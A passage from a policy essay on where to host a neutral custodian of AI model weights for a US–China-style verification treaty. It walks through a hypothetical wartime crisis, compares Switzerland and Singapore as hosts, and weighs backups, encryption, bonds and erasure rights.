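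On day 1, A and B go to war over an island. Neither leaves the AI agreement, because each fears that the other will use the war to train a forbidden model. Enemies sometimes keep up agreements with each other during a war. Ukraine, for example, carried Russian gas to Europe for almost three years after the 2022 invasion. The treaty has no exception for war, so the checks continue, and the custodian confirms that the backup's hash is correct.

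On day 2, C demands that the host cut B off within 48 hours and threatens sanctions on the host's banks. A denies any involvement. A has promised not to ask another state to apply such pressure, but B cannot prove that A broke that promise, and C has promised nothing. The matching promises therefore fail first. The depositors could have reduced this risk by asking their main allies to sign the agreement too, as many governments signed the 1936 protocol on the immunities of the BIS.

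The host's lawyers spend day 3 on the law of neutrality. Under the Fifth Hague Convention of 1907, a neutral state need not stop belligerents from using its telegraph and telephone lines, but any restriction must apply equally to both sides. Cutting off only B would breach this rule if it extends to data links. C replies that the convention also forbids a neutral state to let belligerents use purely military communications installations that they built there before the war, and that the verifier tells B about A's military AI. This argument is weak because the link serves both sides and has a peacetime purpose, but the cabinet can use it as an excuse.

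On day 4, the cabinet issues an emergency order forbidding the custodian to serve B for 90 days. The custodian refuses, citing the no-freeze clause, and the police stay out of the building. The cabinet then orders the telecoms companies to block traffic between the custodian and B. The clause covers suppliers too, but the companies' managers obey the cabinet within the hour. A verdict could be read over a satellite phone, but the code and logs that the verifier must examine are too large to send that way. The checks on B stop and, because verdicts come in pairs, A receives none either, so both depositors have lost access.

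B applies to the tribunal on day 5. The same day, a prosecutor summons one of the custodian's engineers to testify about alleged spying by B, but her immunity protects her from having to testify. An intelligence officer then visits her at home. Immunity cannot prevent the visit, and she could choose to talk. She has no part of the key, so she could describe the system but not unlock the stored file.

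The tribunal orders the host to lift the block on day 7, and the host asks for more time. The arbitration clause has produced a ruling, but the connection is still blocked. Meanwhile C recognises an exiled politician as B's president, and he asks the custodian for a copy of the weights. The custodian refuses because his name is not in the register. The rule on instructions works here, since the custodian does not have to decide who governs B.

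On day 8, the host's government introduces a bill to suspend the agreement immediately, which is one of the events listed in the removal clause. A objects to erasing the weights because the bill might fail and the checks would then be down for weeks. B insists, and the clause requires only one depositor's request. The custodian confirms over its satellite link that the backup is intact and erases the local copy that night. Parliament passes the bill the next morning. The notice clause has failed completely, giving one day's notice instead of two years', and the status clause no longer stops the police. Security officers enter the building at noon but find nothing to seize because the disks are empty.

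The removal clause kept the weights secret only if nobody had already copied them. For four days, the host's intelligence service knew it might soon lose its chance to reach a model running on its territory. A successful copy would have left no trace, so both depositors must now consider whether they have lost secrecy too.

On day 30, the custodian restarts the verifier in the second country. The hash matches, so nobody has altered the file. In peacetime, A would have rejected a site so close to B, but it accepts this one because it has had no verdict on B for almost four weeks.

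In this scenario, the treaty mainly gave the custodian time. It kept the police out for five days, long enough for the custodian to erase the weights, but it never restored the connection. A satellite link with enough capacity for the inspection files would have helped more than stronger treaty wording. So would a domestic law letting the custodian obtain a court order against the telecoms companies on the day they cut the line.

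### Choosing a host

The host gave way because C could hurt it, so depositors should ask who has power over a candidate host before they study its constitution. Few countries with good data centres are independent of both the United States and China. The best available host may be one that depends on each about equally, since it would have something to lose by favouring either.

Singapore comes close to this. Ang (2026), in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Tencent have expanded there, and quotes the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, calling the country "stable" and "trusted". She also describes how moving to Singapore failed to protect the AI company Manus, which transferred its headquarters there from China in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. In April 2026 Beijing ordered the parties to unwind the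 sale, relying on the company's remaining presence in China. A verifier built by a depositor's company would be exposed in the same way, whichever host the depositors chose. Singapore also imposed its own sanctions on Russia in 2022, and its courts would need a statute before they could apply the treaty.

Swiss law is more suitable. The Host State Act lets the cabinet conclude host treaties, after consulting the canton concerned and its neighbours, and allows immunities for bodies set up by treaty. The custodian would have to be non-profit, internationally useful and active in international relations, and its presence would have to be of special interest to Switzerland. It could not be an ordinary non-governmental organization, because the act excludes those from immunities. Switzerland's weakness is its dependence on the EU, whose sanctions it largely adopted in 2022.

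EU members are harder to recommend as hosts for weights that belong to outsiders. The limits that the Conseil d'État pointed out to Luxembourg apply to every member, including the Netherlands, despite its favourable constitution.

If the depositors are the United States and China, Switzerland seems the better choice for legal protection and Singapore for balanced dependence. The scenario suggests giving balance more weight, because political pressure there defeated the no-freeze clause before any court could apply it. In either country, the depositors would also need secure power, cooling and network links, and an assured supply of chips.

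### Practical supports and their limits

A hypothetical calculation shows why even a reliable host needs backup. Nobody has measured how often hosts would interfere with a custodian of weights. If the chance were 2% in any year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one incident in ten years would be 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%.

If a second host has the same risk and acts independently of the first, the chance that both interfere at some point in the ten years is about 3% (0.18 × 0.18). But the chance that at least one does rises to about 33% (1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>). A second readable copy therefore makes a complete loss of access much less likely and a theft more likely.

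The 3% also assumes that the two hosts act independently. If both belonged to one alliance and acted together, the chance of losing both would rise back towards 18%. But if the hosts come from different alliances, B can more easily steal the file from a host allied with it. Scher and Thiergart cite research suggesting that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop. The second host should therefore store only an encrypted copy until the first site fails.

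Encryption makes a seized file unreadable, and better hardware might extend some of that protection to a running model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that hardware-enforced custody could give states a basis for verifiable commitments about where a model runs and who can use it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes using devices on AI chips as the trusted third party, on the grounds that a body all major powers would trust is extremely difficult to find. But the devices' enclosures would have to withstand highly motivated states, and a host would have years of physical access to attack them. The rivals would also have to agree on who makes the devices.

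Even perfect encryption would not stop a host from cutting the power. A host could also keep a seized file and hope that someone eventually breaks the encryption. Splitting the key between the depositors lets either one stop the checks by withholding its part.

A stake in the arrangement gives the host a reason to resist pressure. Rent on the scale of Estonia's payments to Luxembourg would not influence a government facing sanctions. The depositors could instead offer a large research campus, or make the host a party to the AI agreement so that it benefits from the checks. But an ally can always threaten to take away more than the depositors give, and a host that cares about the verdicts of the checks also has a motive to influence them.

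Penalties agreed in advance could bind the host as well as the depositors. The host could post a bond in a third country and forfeit part of it for each day that it blocks the custodian. The penalties should apply to acts that outsiders can see, such as entering the building, cutting a cable or missing a tribunal deadline, because copying is too hard to prove. One objection is that the host might treat the penalty as the price of breaking the agreement, and C might gladly reimburse it for the whole bond. The country that holds the bond could also freeze it.

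The right to destroy the weights is the most useful support and the easiest to abuse. In the scenario, B had good reason to demand erasure, but the demand also gave it three more weeks without inspection. A depositor that planned to cheat could stage a break-in to avoid inspection, and an outsider could stage one to sabotage the agreement. The treaty could require the custodian to restart the verifier elsewhere within a fixed time, treat a depositor that obstructs the restart as having left the AI agreement, and fine any party that caused a false alarm.

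The requirement for an intact backup limits the damage from abuse, but a host could exploit it by first cutting every link, so that the custodian could not confirm the backup exists. The director would then have to choose between possibly destroying the last copy and possibly letting the host read it. The depositors should make that choice in advance, and erasure is the better default because a loss of secrecy is permanent.
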